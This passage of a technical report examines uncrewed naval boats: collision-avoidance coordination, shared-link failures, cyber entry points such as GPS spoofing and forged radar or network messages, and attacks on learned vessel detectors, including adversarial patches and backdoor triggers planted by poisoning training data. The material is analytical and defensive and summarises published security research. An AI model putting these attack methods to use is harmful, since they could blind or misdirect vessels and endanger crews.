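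Both methods depend on the radio link. In the first, the ships choose the same combination because they have all received the same lists. If each ship sends a third of the 159 messages, and the link loses one message in a hundred and doesn't resend it, a ship will miss at least one of its neighbours' messages about two-thirds of the time. Most of these losses would make no difference, but a ship that misses the winning combination will follow a different plan from the others.

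Timing can also cause trouble when vessels exchange plans less formally. If two boats announce at the same time that they will pass ahead, each may respond to the other's message by switching to pass behind, and then both may switch back. A fixed order solves this, for example by having the boat with the lower hull number plan first, but both suppliers have to program the same order.

The simulated ships also had the advantage of committing to complete routes before the encounter began. Real vessels would have to renegotiate as the situation changed, which Lercher and colleagues say will require faster solvers. Most nearby ships would not take part in the negotiation. In one of the team's tests, a ship ignored the rules and went straight to its destination at full speed. It broke none of them because it had the right to hold its course, but the other two ships had to plan around it.

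### Old positions

If a boat cannot learn its neighbours' plans, it can assume the worst about them. Paine and colleagues added a filter that changes a boat's command whenever a neighbour's most dangerous possible movement could bring the two too close together. The filter uses a safety quantity, h:

h = distance² − safe distance²

It requires h to fall no faster than h per second. With a safe distance of 15 m and boats 17 m apart, h is 64, and the gap may shrink by at most 64 ÷ (2 × 17), or about 1.9 metres per second. If the neighbour can approach at 2 metres per second, the boat has to move away slightly. At 20 m apart, the limit is 4.4 metres per second, so two boats of that speed can continue as they were. (This simplified version leaves out how the boats turn.)

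With the filter and the COLREGs behaviours together, the simulation had no collisions and 13 near misses. The filter alone also prevented every collision, but the boats travelled 25 per cent further than they would have without encounters, compared with about 5 per cent for the combination.

The filter assumes that each boat knows where its neighbours are, which is difficult with late reports. A boat making 30 knots covers 15.4 metres a second, so after ten seconds:

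position error = 15.4 m/s × 10 s ≈ 154 m

That is about ten times the safe distance in the simulation. Software can reduce the error by assuming the neighbour has kept its last reported course and speed. If the neighbour has turned at 3 degrees a second throughout, the predicted position is wrong by about 40 m and the predicted heading by 30 degrees.

Prediction increases the position error if the neighbour stops suddenly just after its last report. After ten seconds, the predicted position would be 154 m ahead of the real boat and still moving, while the last reported position would be nearly right. A cautious design assumes a silent neighbour could be anywhere it could have reached since that report. For this boat, that is a circle with a radius of 154 m after ten seconds and more than 900 m after a minute. In a group of 20 boats, a few silent ones could leave the rest with no safe route.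 A boat's own radar and cameras can shrink the circle if they detect the neighbour.

### The collision of July 2025

Two uncrewed boats from rival builders collided during a US Navy test off California in July 2025. According to *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a Reuters report published in Dawn, one boat stalled unexpectedly, and another hit its starboard side while officials were trying to fix a software fault. The Maritime Executive judged from the video that the stopped boat was a Saronic Corsair and the moving one a BlackSea GARC. The towing accident in June also reportedly involved a GARC.

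The brief video shows a grey boat adrift and a black one approaching from starboard at high speed. The black boat hits a wave, comes out of the water, strikes the grey boat and rides over its foredeck, then appears to continue on its course.

The video does not show whether software or a person was steering the black boat, whether its sensors had detected the grey one, or whether somebody had turned off its collision avoidance for the test. The footage is consistent with an old position report for the stalled boat, a remote operator looking at the wrong screen, or a camera that lost sight of the low grey hull among the waves.

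The only explanation in Dawn's account comes from one anonymous person with direct knowledge of the matter, who also explained the towing accident. This person blamed both events on faulty software and human mistakes, and said that the onboard systems and the external autonomy software had failed to communicate properly. The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment, and no public finding establishes the cause.

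If the anonymous account is right, an interface fault may have stopped the grey boat, and no coordination rule would have prevented that. But the collision also required a second failure, because whoever or whatever was steering the black boat was responsible for avoiding a stationary boat, regardless of why it had stopped.

After the collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which had acquired technology for the tests, indefinitely paused a contract with L3Harris worth close to $20 million, according to two people familiar with the matter. L3Harris provided autonomy software for some of the vessels, but Dawn did not report that either boat in the collision used this software. The Pentagon did not answer questions about the pause, and an L3Harris executive said the company stood behind the product's safety. The pause suggests that officials had concerns about the contract, but it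 is weak evidence about what caused the collision.

### When many boats fail together

In another Navy test a month later, a global outage of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, left two dozen uncrewed vessels drifting off California and halted operations for almost an hour. MarineLink's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon’s Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026), a Reuters report, bases this on internal Navy documents and a person familiar with the matter. In the weeks before the outage, intermittent connection problems had disrupted another series of tests, for reasons that were not immediately clear.

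When boats share one link, a single failure cuts off all of them at once, even though the link may be as reliable for each boat as a separate one. Suppose any one link is down for 0.1 per cent of the time, or about nine hours a year. Two boats with independent links will both be out of contact at the same moment for about half a minute a year. If 24 boats share one link, all of them will be out of contact for the full nine hours. An operator can usually steer the rest of a group around one boat that has lost contact, but can't steer any of them when the shared link is down.

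A response that is safe for one boat can cause a collision when many boats carry it out together. Suppose the boats are travelling in line and each stops when it loses its link. If one stops in 60 m and the boat 80 m behind it needs 150 m, the second will hit the first.

A link can also fail because too many boats are using it. In April 2025, the Navy tested uncrewed boats and flying drones together in California, and Starlink struggled with the amount of data needed to control them. In its safety report, which Reuters reviewed, the Navy wrote that reliance on Starlink had "exposed limitations under multiple-vehicle load". Testing one boat at a time may never reveal such a fault, which is most likely when many boats are operating close together and most need to coordinate.

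Bryan Clark, an autonomous warfare expert at the Hudson Institute, told Reuters that the benefits of a cheap, widely available service outweigh the risk of outages disrupting operations. He argued that users accept the weaknesses in return for "the ubiquity it provides". His argument is persuasive for tests and peacetime patrols, where an hour's interruption mostly means an hour's delay. But it depends on outages remaining rare and short, and on the boats being able to wait them out safely. It also depends on outages being accidental, whereas an enemy would try to cause one at the worst possible time.

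Boats that use Starlink could also carry a slow backup radio for sending positions and stop orders when Starlink fails. If 24 boats each send a 100-byte position report every second, they need about 19 kilobits per second in total, while one video stream can easily use a hundred times as much. The backup would help only if it failed for different reasons than Starlink, and the April report also found problems with radios from Silvus and a network system from Viasat.

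Boats can share other points of failure, such as a controlling ship or a shore centre. A US Navy carrier strike group sailed with an uncrewed surface vessel for the first time in October 2026, and Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* raises the question of what happens to such vessels if the ship controlling them is lost. *An Outlook on the Future Marine Traffic Management System for Autonomous Ships* (Martelli, Virdis and colleagues, 2021) proposed a shore centre to coordinate traffic in busy coastal waters. If part of it failed, each ship would still use its own system to avoid collisions, but the ships would no longer coordinate. They would have to rely on the COLREGs in crowded water, where conflicts between three or more vessels are most common.

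Running identical software on every boat makes disagreements like the one over Rule 14 less likely, but it also means that every boat has the same flaws. If two different detection programs each miss an unlit skiff 5 per cent of the time, for unrelated reasons, both will miss it only 0.25 per cent of the time. Two copies of the same program, on boats in nearly the same place, may both miss it almost 5 per cent of the time, so the second boat adds little protection.

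Vessels running identical programs can also make the same move at the same time. In a head-on test in *Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation* (2025), two simulated vessels produced the same control input. This works because vessels meeting head-on are both supposed to turn to starboard. But if each slows down to let the other go first, both will wait, and then both may start again together.

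Navies therefore have to weigh the risk that vessels in a mixed fleet will disagree against the risk that vessels in a uniform fleet will fail at the same time. The best compromise is probably to standardise what vessels have to agree on, such as the passing distance that counts as a risk and the order in which they plan, while varying the sensors, detection software and links. Suppliers could then build different products to the same written interpretation of the COLREGs.

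### Crewed ships nearby

Crews on other ships have to judge an uncrewed boat mainly by how it moves. *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships* (2022) notes that there were no autonomous vessels in the 1970s, when the COLREGs were written. Officers are therefore used to assuming that a person chose each manoeuvre. An officer who sees a boat make one large turn can infer that somebody has noticed the officer's ship and chosen to pass behind it. A series of small corrections looks more like poor steering or nobody keeping watch.

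Small boats' manoeuvres are especially hard to see from another ship. A boat 5 m long, seen from the side at one nautical mile, covers about 0.15 degrees, less than a third of the width of the full moon. An officer can hardly see a 10-degree change of heading at that distance and has to wait for the radar track to show it. A change of speed is even harder to see. Paine and colleagues found that their combined system encouraged boats to slow down and let an encounter resolve, which was safe and efficient in simulation. An officer on a stand-on ship might conclude that the boat was taking no action and start their own manoeuvre, as Rule 17 allows.

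The same team also tested its filter on the water with three uncrewed craft and a small crewed boat, whose driver deliberately ignored the COLREGs at times and tried to go straight across. The vessels completed several rounds over about an hour, and the filter prevented collisions. In one round with the filter alone, the largest uncrewed craft made several sharp turns and then reversed direction. This kept it safe, but a crew would have had little basis for predicting its next move. The three craft had different hulls and sensors but ran the same autonomy software, so the trial is better evidence about fleets with different hulls than about fleets with software from different suppliers.

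Simulations of mixed traffic usually leave out how a human crew would react. *Intelligent Sailing Model* tested its software in 2,000 scenarios with one other moving vessel, and about 3 to 4 per cent ended in a collision. The collisions happened when the other vessel did not react as the traffic rules require. A real crew might have swerved in time, or might have misread the software's manoeuvre and turned the wrong way, so the collision rate with real crews could be higher or lower.

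A crew in doubt can radio the boat, but a person has to answer. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) notes that one remote operator may supervise several vessels over delayed or degraded links, while their duties in mixed traffic remain ambiguous. Suppose one operator is responsible for six boats, and all six stop in a shipping lane when a shared link fails. If the operator spends 30 seconds on each boat once contact returns, the crew of a ship approaching the last one will wait two and a half minutes for an answer.

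## New routes for an attacker through networks, sensors and links

An accidental outage can leave a group of uncrewed boats without an operator, as the Starlink failure did. An attacker could cause an outage on purpose, or use a working link to send false data or commands. A vessel's attack surface is every point where somebody could put data or commands into its systems or take data out. On the converted patrol boat, it includes the antennas, the network sockets and the laptop a technician brings aboard.

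A trust boundary is where data passes from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one, and where the receiving side should check it. If a patrol boat's old engine controls accepted commands only from a console in a locked wheelhouse, the wheelhouse door was the boundary. Once a cable connects the autonomy computer to those controls, the door no longer protects them, and engineers have to build a new boundary somewhere along the cable.

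Risk depends on the likelihood of an attack and its physical consequences, as well as on the number of ways in. If an attacker feeds a false position to a crewed ship, the ship appears in the wrong place on the chart, and an officer may notice that the lighthouse is on the wrong side. On an uncrewed boat, the same false position can lead to a rudder order within a second or two.

### Where an attacker could get in

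Each line below follows false data from its entry point towards the rudder and engines. Most modern ships already have satellite positioning, AIS and radar, but autonomy changes how the ship uses their data.

- Satellite positioning: false radio signals → receiver → the boat's estimate of its own position → every course the software plans
- AIS: reports of ships that do not exist → receiver → the software's list of nearby vessels → collision-avoidance turns
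- Radar: altered images on the ship's network → tracking software → collision-avoidance turns
- Remote-control links: forged or repeated orders → radio → platform control system → rudder and engines (jamming the radio triggers the lost-link behaviour instead)
- Gateway to the machinery controls: a compromised program on the autonomy computer → gateway → steering, engines, power and pumps
- Update and maintenance channels: an infected chart update, memory stick or service laptop → onboard computers → sensor data or orders
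- Suppliers: altered software or parts → installation at the yard → every vessel with that product

A mistaken command, like the one reported in the towing accident, can arrive by the same remote-control route as a forged one, so some defences protect against both.

The argument that autonomy makes a ship more vulnerable has three premises, each open to reasonable objection: older ship networks accept every message, autonomy connects those networks to systems outside the ship, and software now acts on data that an officer used to question.

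### Networks that accept every message

Much navigation equipment uses one standard for short text messages and another for radar images. Longo, Russo and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking (and defending) the Maritime Radar System*, point out that both standards depend on the network being trustworthy. Neither gives a receiver a way to check who sent a message, and any device on the network can listen and add messages. Text messages carry a checksum, but it protects against electrical noise, not forgery. Ships can serve for up to 40 years and new navigation systems are expensive, so the team expects these weaknesses to last.

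*An Attack on an Integrated Navigation System* (Lund, Hareide and Jøsok, 2018) describes the best-known demonstration, carried out with the Royal Norwegian Navy off Bergen, Norway, in August 2017. The vessel's navigation system combined GPS and other sensors into one feed for several bridge workstations. The researchers put malicious software on one workstation and left another clean for comparison. In four test runs, the position shown on the infected workstation drifted away from the vessel's real track once the vessel reached a chosen place. The software could also crash the workstation. The GPS receiver worked correctly throughout, but the software altered its data on the way to the chart.

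The system had no internet connection, and nobody had weakened it for the test. The work took less than two person-months. However, the team had help that an outsider would lack, including a visit to an identical vessel, technical documents and access to experts on the system. Lund and colleagues argue that a state or a large criminal organisation could learn nearly as much by buying the same system, except for one password.

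During the Bergen tests, the researchers also connected a small computer to the vessel's network and had it send GPS positions, which the workstations could not distinguish from the real ones. A related survey by Lund, Gulland and colleagues, in *Integrity of Integrated Navigation Systems*, suggests that the vessel was fairly typical. Of the 22 navigation systems on the market that they compared, 20 used ordinary Ethernet or had ports for it. The survey relied mostly on brochures, many of them several years old, but a navy is likely to find systems of that age on a ship it wants to convert.

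One objection is that such attacks are difficult and rare. Navigation systems differ from ship to ship, and Longo and colleagues accept that attacking one successfully is not easy. They cite a review that found only 46 maritime cyber incidents between 2010 and 2020, few compared with other industries. That count leaves out attacks that nobody noticed or reported, but many warnings come from security companies, which have a reason to exaggerate. The first premise is therefore well supported as a description of older networks and of how much an attacker could do once inside, but it does not show how often attackers get in.

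### Connections to the outside

Hareide (2018) observes in *Enhancing Navigator Competence by Demonstrating Maritime Cyber Security* that navigators traditionally worked more or less cut off from the rest of the world, but their instruments increasingly share networks. Twelve of the 22 systems in the survey offered an internet connection for chart updates. A ship may therefore have an outside link before anyone adds autonomy. The larger change is that a connection that used to deliver charts now delivers orders to the engines.

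In *A Comparative Risk Analysis on CyberShip System with STPA-Sec, STRIDE and CORAS*, Sahay, Sepulveda Estay and colleagues (2022) recount a 2017 case from the Danish Centre for Cyber Security. Ransomware spread from a ship's administrative system to its operational technology, the computers that monitor and control machinery, and disrupted the power supply. The crew could not fix the problem and had to call for IT support. On an uncrewed boat, the same power failure could also cut the link that support staff would need.

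Isolating the ship's controls helps, because an attacker then needs somebody to carry the malicious software aboard and has more trouble adjusting it later. But the Bergen system was isolated, and the researchers got in by plugging in a device. Lund and colleagues also mention a large tanker whose chart computer was infected by a memory stick during a chart update. Fewer people come aboard an uncrewed boat at sea, but there is no crew to stop someone who does.

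Isolation also makes it harder to detect that a vessel has been compromised. Security staff can fully examine an isolated system only when it is connected at base, according to *Towards an Active, Autonomous and Intelligent Cyber Defense of Military Systems* (Theron, Kott and colleagues, 2018), a NATO research group's concept paper. On a six-week patrol without a link, a problem that began on the second day could go unnoticed until the boat returns.

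One-way gateways isolate systems more selectively. They physically allow data to pass in only one direction, so a ship can send engine readings ashore while nothing comes back. They cannot completely separate the autonomy software from the machinery, because the software has to send orders, but the ship's own sensors could feed the autonomy computer through one. An attacker who took over that computer could not then use the same connection to alter the positions on the bridge display, and a boarding crew could still trust those positions.

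Software that only advises a crew can stay behind a one-way gateway, but a vessel that steers itself needs at least one path into the machinery controls. Remote operation needs another path from outside the hull. Engineers can restrict these paths but cannot remove them, because the functions depend on them.

### Acting on data without an officer

In 2017, more than 20 vessels in the Black Sea reported false GPS positions in what Lund and colleagues describe as an apparent mass spoofing attack. The error was so large that people could see it. Software can also catch this kind of error with a simple check that rejects a position that jumps 20 miles in a second.

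A gradual error is more dangerous than a sudden one. In *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals*, Bhatti and Humphreys (2017) demonstrated that an attacker could control a surface vessel by broadcasting counterfeit civil GPS signals. They found that ships depend crucially on satellites for navigation, even when they have many other good sensors, and that an attacker can disguise the deception. Military receivers can use encrypted signals that are much harder to counterfeit, but a converted ship may still have a civil receiver feeding one of its older systems. The Black Sea reports and this demonstration show that the threat is real, but both are too old to show how often ships face it now.

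Simple arithmetic explains why gradual errors are hard to catch. Software can check GPS by dead reckoning, which means estimating the position from the last known one using heading and speed through the water. An unmeasured current makes this estimate wrong:

dead-reckoning error = current speed × time

With a current of one knot (0.51 m/s), the error reaches 100 m in about three and a quarter minutes. An alarm set to 100 m would therefore go off repeatedly in ordinary tides. The software could avoid this by using GPS to estimate the current, but then a slow false drift in the GPS position would look like a current. A sensor that measures speed over the seabed would help in shallow water. Radar ranges to a charted headland would also help.

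A false position could already turn a crewed ship, because eight of the 22 surveyed systems let the chart software steer the autopilot along a route. But the officer on watch could still look outside and take the wheel.

Defenders of autonomy can reply that software compares sensors more often than a tired officer does, and the Bergen tests partly support them. The workstation also received GPS data through a separate serial cable, and an alarm sounded when the two positions disagreed. The researchers thought that more sophisticated malware could alter both positions. International standards require navigation systems to compare redundant sources, but according to Lund and colleagues' survey, this protects better against broken equipment than against an attacker who can change several sources at once. The alarm also didn't show which position was right. An officer would check by taking a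 bearing on something ashore, but an uncrewed boat needs a rule for what to do next.

In the radar study, Longo and colleagues tested a more complete deception. They connected a simulated ship's network to a radar display widely used on naval and commercial ships. With malicious software already on the network, they ran three attacks 25 times each. One disrupted the image, another added a nonexistent ship on a crossing course, and the third made a slower ship ahead appear to be moving safely away.

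All 75 runs met the team's definition of success, which was based on the output of the radar's tracking function. For example, the false ship had to trigger the collision alert. No officers took part, so the test did not measure how many people would have believed the display. That matters less for an uncrewed boat, because its collision-avoidance software acts on radar tracks of this kind. If the false ship appeared to starboard, the patrol boat would have to give way to it, perhaps by turning towards a real ship. The attack also produced matching AIS reports, so comparing radar with AIS would not have exposed it. A camera or a second radar on a separate network might have revealed the deception.

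Removing the crew probably prevents some cyber attacks but makes the remaining ones harder to recover from. *An Operational Approach to Maritime Cyber Resilience* (2021) refers to a common assumption that human error causes more than half of successful cyber attacks, but adds that people are also expected to solve the problem when technology fails. With nobody aboard, no sailor can plug an infected memory stick into the chart computer. Technicians and remote operators can still make mistakes, though, and one technician may service twenty boats.

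The third premise is the strongest. It holds best for a vessel whose sensors all share one old network, and is much weaker for a vessel that has independent sensors and responds sensibly when their readings conflict. Conversion seems to add risk more by worsening the consequences of an attack than by giving attackers new ways in.

### Three methods of looking for threats

Engineers have several methods for finding these weaknesses before an attacker does. Sahay and colleagues applied three of them to the same model of a crewed ship, not to a real vessel. In the model, a bridge controller sends orders to an engine controller, which operates pumps for the ballast tanks that hold water to keep the ship balanced.

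In STPA-Sec, analysts start from the losses the owner wants to avoid and work out how each order could lead to one. Harm can result when a controller gives an order, fails to give it, gives it too early or too late, or continues it for too long or too short a time. For the order to start the ballast pump, the team listed 17 such cases. In some, every component works but the bridge controller has passed on the wrong values, so the method also finds ordinary interface faults. It did not show how an attacker might take over the engine controller, and it barely covered the theft of information.

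STRIDE instead checks each component against six threats: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining unauthorised rights). The team applied it to three components, which gave 18 ratings. Seven were high, four for the bridge controller and three for the engine controller. The ballast pump had no high ratings because an attacker would have to get through other systems first. STRIDE is good for listing computer threats, but it does not cover safety risks such as a worn pump that overfills a tank.

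CORAS diagrams trace a path from a cause to a loss. One path runs from poor virus protection on the chart computer to false information on the bridge, and then to a ship on the wrong route. The diagrams also include untrained crew and neglected maintenance. However, CORAS has no systematic way of listing threats, so the result depends on which ones the experts think of. The team recommends using STRIDE's list as a starting point for the other two methods. None of the three covers the attacker's skill or how easily someone could exploit a weakness, unless the analysts add them.

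The 17 cases and 18 ratings do not show which method is better, because the team applied STPA-Sec to one order and STRIDE to three components. The team also had no record of real attacks on the ship to check the results against.

For a conversion, the most important CORAS rating is the one for rerouting and collision, which the team considered unlikely because the crew watches the surroundings through the window and would notice. It gave changes in speed or ballast a medium rating because these could go unnoticed for a while. The reason for the low rating disappears on an uncrewed vessel, but a navy that reuses the old ship's risk assessment could keep that rating without noticing that it depended on the crew. The STRIDE analysis also gave information disclosure a low rating, which may suit a cargo ship but not a naval vessel whose position is secret.

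A conversion team could use STRIDE at each entry point and STPA-Sec for each order that crosses the new interface. If 50 kinds of order each produced 17 cases, the team would have 850 to examine, so it makes sense to start with orders to the rudder and engines.

### Cyber rules for ships

Classification societies set technical rules for ships and inspect them. Their international association, IACS, has published two sets of cyber requirements, UR E26 for the whole ship and UR E27 for the equipment that suppliers provide. According to *IACS Unified Requirements on Cyber Resilience* (2023), a bulletin from the American society ABS, UR E26 has 17 requirements in five groups: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. UR E26 also requires a test procedure that covers construction, commissioning and annual surveys.

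Neither set is mandatory for a converted warship. The requirements bind only ships contracted for construction on or after 1 July 2024. IACS's *UR E26* (2023) also lists "ships of war and troopships" and cargo ships under 500 gross tonnage among the vessels for which it is only non-mandatory guidance, and IACS's *UR E27* (2023) has the same exceptions. A new naval drone boat would therefore be exempt as well. MarineLink's *IACS Enhances Its Cyber Safety Unified Requirements* reports that IACS separated mandatory from optional coverage because the rules were difficult to apply to smaller and unconventional vessels.

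Further rules may not close this gap. The 27 EU member states and the European Commission have jointly proposed a maritime cyber code, but it would be optional (*Proposal for a new output to develop non-mandatory maritime cyber code*).

A navy can still make the IACS requirements binding by writing them into a contract. The paperwork for UR E27 would be particularly useful in a conversion, because it includes an inventory of the computer systems, diagrams of how they connect and a plan for managing changes. On a 20-year-old ship, the people compiling the inventory may be the first to trace every cable. Some suppliers may no longer exist, so parts of the paperwork could be impossible to complete.

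### Defences for an older ship, and what they cost

The easiest defence is to limit what each program and user can do. The Bergen workstation ran with full administrator rights. A restricted account would have forced the researchers to devise a more sophisticated attack. Restricting the account adds no delay to steering, though a technician may need another password to make an urgent repair. Antivirus software would probably have helped less. Only two of the 60 antivirus programs to which Lund and colleagues submitted their malicious software flagged it.

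A filtering gateway between the autonomy computer and the machinery controls can reject messages that are not on an approved list and values outside a set range. It suits old equipment because the controllers do not have to change. The filter usually adds very little delay, but it can block a legitimate order. If it refuses heading changes of more than 60 degrees, for example, it could stop a boat from turning hard to avoid a swimmer. It also cannot detect a false order that passes both checks. If a patrol boat needs to steer 130 degrees to pass behind a cargo ship, the filter could still accept a false order to steer 100.

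To counter forgery, Lund and colleagues propose in their survey that the unit that collects sensor data digitally sign each message with a secret key, and that each workstation check the signature with the matching public key. A time stamp or sequence number prevents an attacker from reusing an old message. The ship needs no internet connection, because the manufacturer or owner can issue the keys in advance.

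If signing and checking took 5 milliseconds, a boat making 20 knots would travel about 5 cm in that time, so the delay matters little. Availability is a bigger concern. If a crew replaces a failed collection unit at sea and has no valid key for the new one, the boat will reject data from its own sensors. Signatures also cannot reveal false satellite signals, because the unit signs whatever position it receives. A vessel therefore needs separate defences for its satellite receiver and its network.

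Remote orders also need digital signatures. The numbered handovers described earlier prevent confusion between two honest operators, but an attacker could forge a number. If 24 boats each send a 100-byte position report every second, adding a typical 64-byte signature to each report would raise the load from about 19 to 31 kilobits per second, which a modest backup radio could still carry. Signatures do not stop jamming, so each boat still needs a safe way to behave when it loses the link.

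A passive monitor only listens to the network, so it adds no delay and requires no changes to the ship's equipment. Longo and colleagues built one that learns how the ship's radar normally sends data and flags departures from the pattern. It caught between 99.2 and 100 per cent of the malicious packets in their three attacks, and wrongly flagged about 0.1 per cent of all packets. Because radar sends so many packets, that rate produced more than 90 false positives per ten-minute run in the longest tests. A practical version would have to group them into far fewer alarms. The designers have also tested the monitor only against their own attacks.

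A false alarm distracts a crew, but an uncrewed boat may lose the use of its radar if the software responds by ignoring the suspect sensor. Madsen, Grov and colleagues (2024) explain in *Exploring reinforcement learning for incident response in autonomous military vehicles* how a response can do more harm than the attack. For example, a light blinking strangely might be leaking data, but shutting down the computer that controls it could disable other equipment and crash the vehicle. They trained a program to choose responses, such as restoring a component that an attacker had switched off, and ran it on a real military ground vehicle. They consider the approach viable, but assumed that the attack had already been detected reliably by other means. A ground vehicle can also usually stop while it recovers, which is not always safe for a boat.

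Updates involve a similar trade-off. A quick security fix closes a known weakness, but it also changes software that engineers have tested with the ship. If retesting takes six weeks, the navy must either keep the ship in port or let it sail with a weakness that others may know about. Separating the security software from the steering software shortens the wait, because a fix to one requires less retesting of the other.

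An attacker can also exploit any automatic response. If the patrol boat slows to 4 knots whenever its position sources disagree, someone with a cheap transmitter may be able to slow it whenever they like. But if the boat ignores the disagreement, it could run aground. A graded response is probably best. In open water, the boat could continue on compass and radar while it alerts its operator, and slow down only when a shoal or another vessel lies within the range of its possible position error. The boat would lose less time to false alarms and jamming, but its engineers would need a realistic estimate of how large that error could be.

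## Attacks on the learned components

If an uncrewed boat relies on a learned detector to find other vessels, an attacker can sometimes stop or misdirect the boat by exploiting what the detector learned, without breaking into the boat's network or transmitting false signals.

These attacks require different kinds of access. An attacker who crafts an input needs access to the scene in front of the camera or to the image on its way to the detector. Poisoning requires access to the training data, or to the finished model before somebody installs it. Provoking a manoeuvre requires only another vessel and a good guess at the boat's rule for choosing a course, and it works even when every sensor reading is accurate.

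### Altering what the detector sees

A detector scores each possible object in an image and reports those whose scores pass a threshold. Suppose that, in a much simplified detector, 10,000 pixels each move the score by 0.01 points per unit of brightness, some up and some down. Random noise of one unit per pixel typically shifts the score by about 1 point, because most of the changes cancel. An attacker who knows which way each pixel counts can change every pixel by one unit in the direction that lowers the score, reducing it by 100 points. A faint pattern can therefore hide a ship that the detector would still find in much heavier random noise.

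An attacker with open-box access has the detector's internal numbers and can calculate these directions. If access is closed-box, the attacker can only try inputs and observe the results, or build the pattern on another detector and hope it also works on the target.

Lee and Lee (2023), in *Evaluating the Vulnerability of YOLOv5 to Adversarial Attacks*, used stored images to test how well patterns calculated on one model work against another. They trained YOLOv5, a popular open-source detector, on labelled video frames from Singapore waters, and its accuracy on unaltered test images was 0.896. They then altered the images with patterns calculated on six general-purpose image-recognition models. When each pixel could change by up to a tenth of its full range, a change they thought people would mistake for optical noise, one of the subtler methods cut accuracy to between 0.61 and 0.73. When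 the limit was three times as high, the crudest method cut it to 0.13 or less.

The paper presents this as poisoning of training data, but its results section describes feeding altered images to a detector already trained on clean ones, so the results are evidence about crafted inputs. The tables have no comparison with random noise of the same strength, so some of the loss in performance at the highest settings may come from noise alone.

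An attacker needs access to the camera feed to alter a whole image, and with that access could probably take over the boat more simply. Walter, Barrett and Tam (2023) reached this conclusion in *A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems* after red-teaming a real boat, which means attacking it with the owner's permission. The boat was Bauza, an experimental Royal Navy boat that the University of Plymouth operates. They were more worried about patches, which are patterns that somebody could print and attach to an object. One patch, made without access to the detector's internals, hid a vessel completely. But the team added the patch to the image digitally, and rain and poor light had already reduced the detector's confidence in that vessel to 0.57.

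*When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) measured how often patches succeed. The study concerns shore cameras that watch for hostile drone boats, but a vessel's own lookout software can use the same kinds of detector. All the patches were added digitally, to 33 to 37 images per detector. They hid the craft in 18 to 23 per cent of attempts when built with open-box access to the detector, 18 to 29 per cent when built on a related detector, and 5 to 8 per cent when built on a different type. None of 420 attempts made a detector relabel a hostile craft as a harmless one. Reifschneider left out images in which simulated weather or blur had already hidden the craft. A test that included such images would count misses caused by spray as patch successes.

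These samples are small, but they suggest that a navy gains some protection if attackers don't know which type of detector its boats use.

### Poisoning and hidden triggers

Poisoning corrupts a detector during training. Crude poisoning, such as swapping labels at random, lowers accuracy, which developers are likely to notice. A hidden trigger is harder to find. The attacker adds a distinctive mark to some training pictures and changes their labels, so the detector learns to classify any ship with the mark by the mark alone. The detector works normally when the mark is absent, so an ordinary accuracy test will not expose the trigger.

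Bauza's lost-link behaviour depends on a camera. If the radio link fails, the boat continues its mission as long as the detector finds no objects, and stops and loiters if it finds one. Walter and colleagues trained a detector on poisoned data and ran it at sea. It recognised another vessel correctly until a multicoloured flag came into view, then stopped recognising it. They report that the uncrewed boat crashed into the vessel as a result.

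For the riskier runs, the team used a much smaller boat with the same software and kept the throttle under manual control. Sunlight affected the attack, and salt and water drops on the camera housing weakened both the attack and normal detection. The trial shows that a hidden trigger can work at sea, but the paper gives no success rate.

Some poisoning attacks leave the labels on training images correct, so a person who checks the images finds nothing wrong. In *Vulnerability of Clean-Label Poisoning Attack for Object Detection* (2023), Lee and Lee imagined a case in which pirates publish a useful-looking dataset of ships, a developer trains a detector on it, and the detector later mistakes the pirates' boat for a ferry. In tests on stored video, the poisoned detector misclassified all 168 frames of one clip and none of the 528 frames of another, a difference that an average over the two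 clips would hide.

*Adversarial Attack on Autonomous Ships Navigation*, a more recent poisoning study on stored Singapore images, reports a considerable loss of accuracy, especially for small and mid-sized vessels. Small craft, which the camera is most likely to miss, often carry no AIS transmitter, so the ship may depend on its camera more for them than for larger vessels.

Bauza's developers started from a pre-trained open-source model, trained it further on a cloud service and gathered some of their training pictures from the web. An attacker could interfere at any of these points, and further training on clean pictures does not necessarily remove a trigger. On a converted ship, the detector may be a finished product from a supplier who shares neither the pictures nor the training records. If a navy installs that product on 30 vessels, the same trigger will work on all of them.

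### Provoking a manoeuvre

A boat that follows published rules is partly predictable, and an opponent can use this. Under Bauza's lost-link rule, for example, the boat stops for anything in view while its link is down. An attacker who jammed the link could therefore hold the boat in place with an ordinary dinghy, even if the detector worked correctly.

An opponent can also exploit the patrol boat's compliance with the COLREGs. Suppose the boat is heading east at 12 knots when a small craft approaches from starboard. The patrol boat turns 40 degrees to pass behind it and holds the new course for three minutes, which takes it about 710 m south of its route. If another craft appears each time the patrol boat tries to turn back, three encounters will push it more than 2 km south, perhaps towards a shoal. Each of the small craft could appear to be obeying the rules.

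An attacker with a copy of the learned steering policy could also run an automated search like the one Müller and colleagues used in training, find encounters in which the policy breaks a give-way rule, and then recreate them at sea.

A human officer has to give way too, but would probably become suspicious by the second encounter. Software could count repeated encounters, alert the operator, and slow the boat instead of turning it when it is already far from its route. The boat could not safely stop giving way, because the next craft might be a fishing boat with no part in the plan. Designers could also have the boat choose at random among safe manoeuvres, but this would make it harder to predict for honest crews as well as for an opponent.

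### From a missed ship to a late turn

A detector's mistake matters only if it changes what the vessel does. Suppose a 25-metre trawler without AIS is stopped across the patrol boat's path.

The patrol boat is making 12 knots (6.2 m/s), and its camera normally detects such a trawler at 800 m. The tracking software waits for five seconds of steady detections before it accepts a contact, and planning and steering take another 2.5 seconds. The boat travels 46 m in that time, so it starts to turn 754 m from the trawler. Even the slower of the two hulls described earlier, which takes about 45 seconds and 270 m to move 50 m sideways, has plenty of room.

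Now suppose a patch hides the trawler until the boat is 200 m away. The same delays leave 154 m for the turn. The boat reaches the trawler 25 seconds later and has moved only about 10 m sideways. Since the trawler extends 12.5 m on either side of the original track, the two collide.

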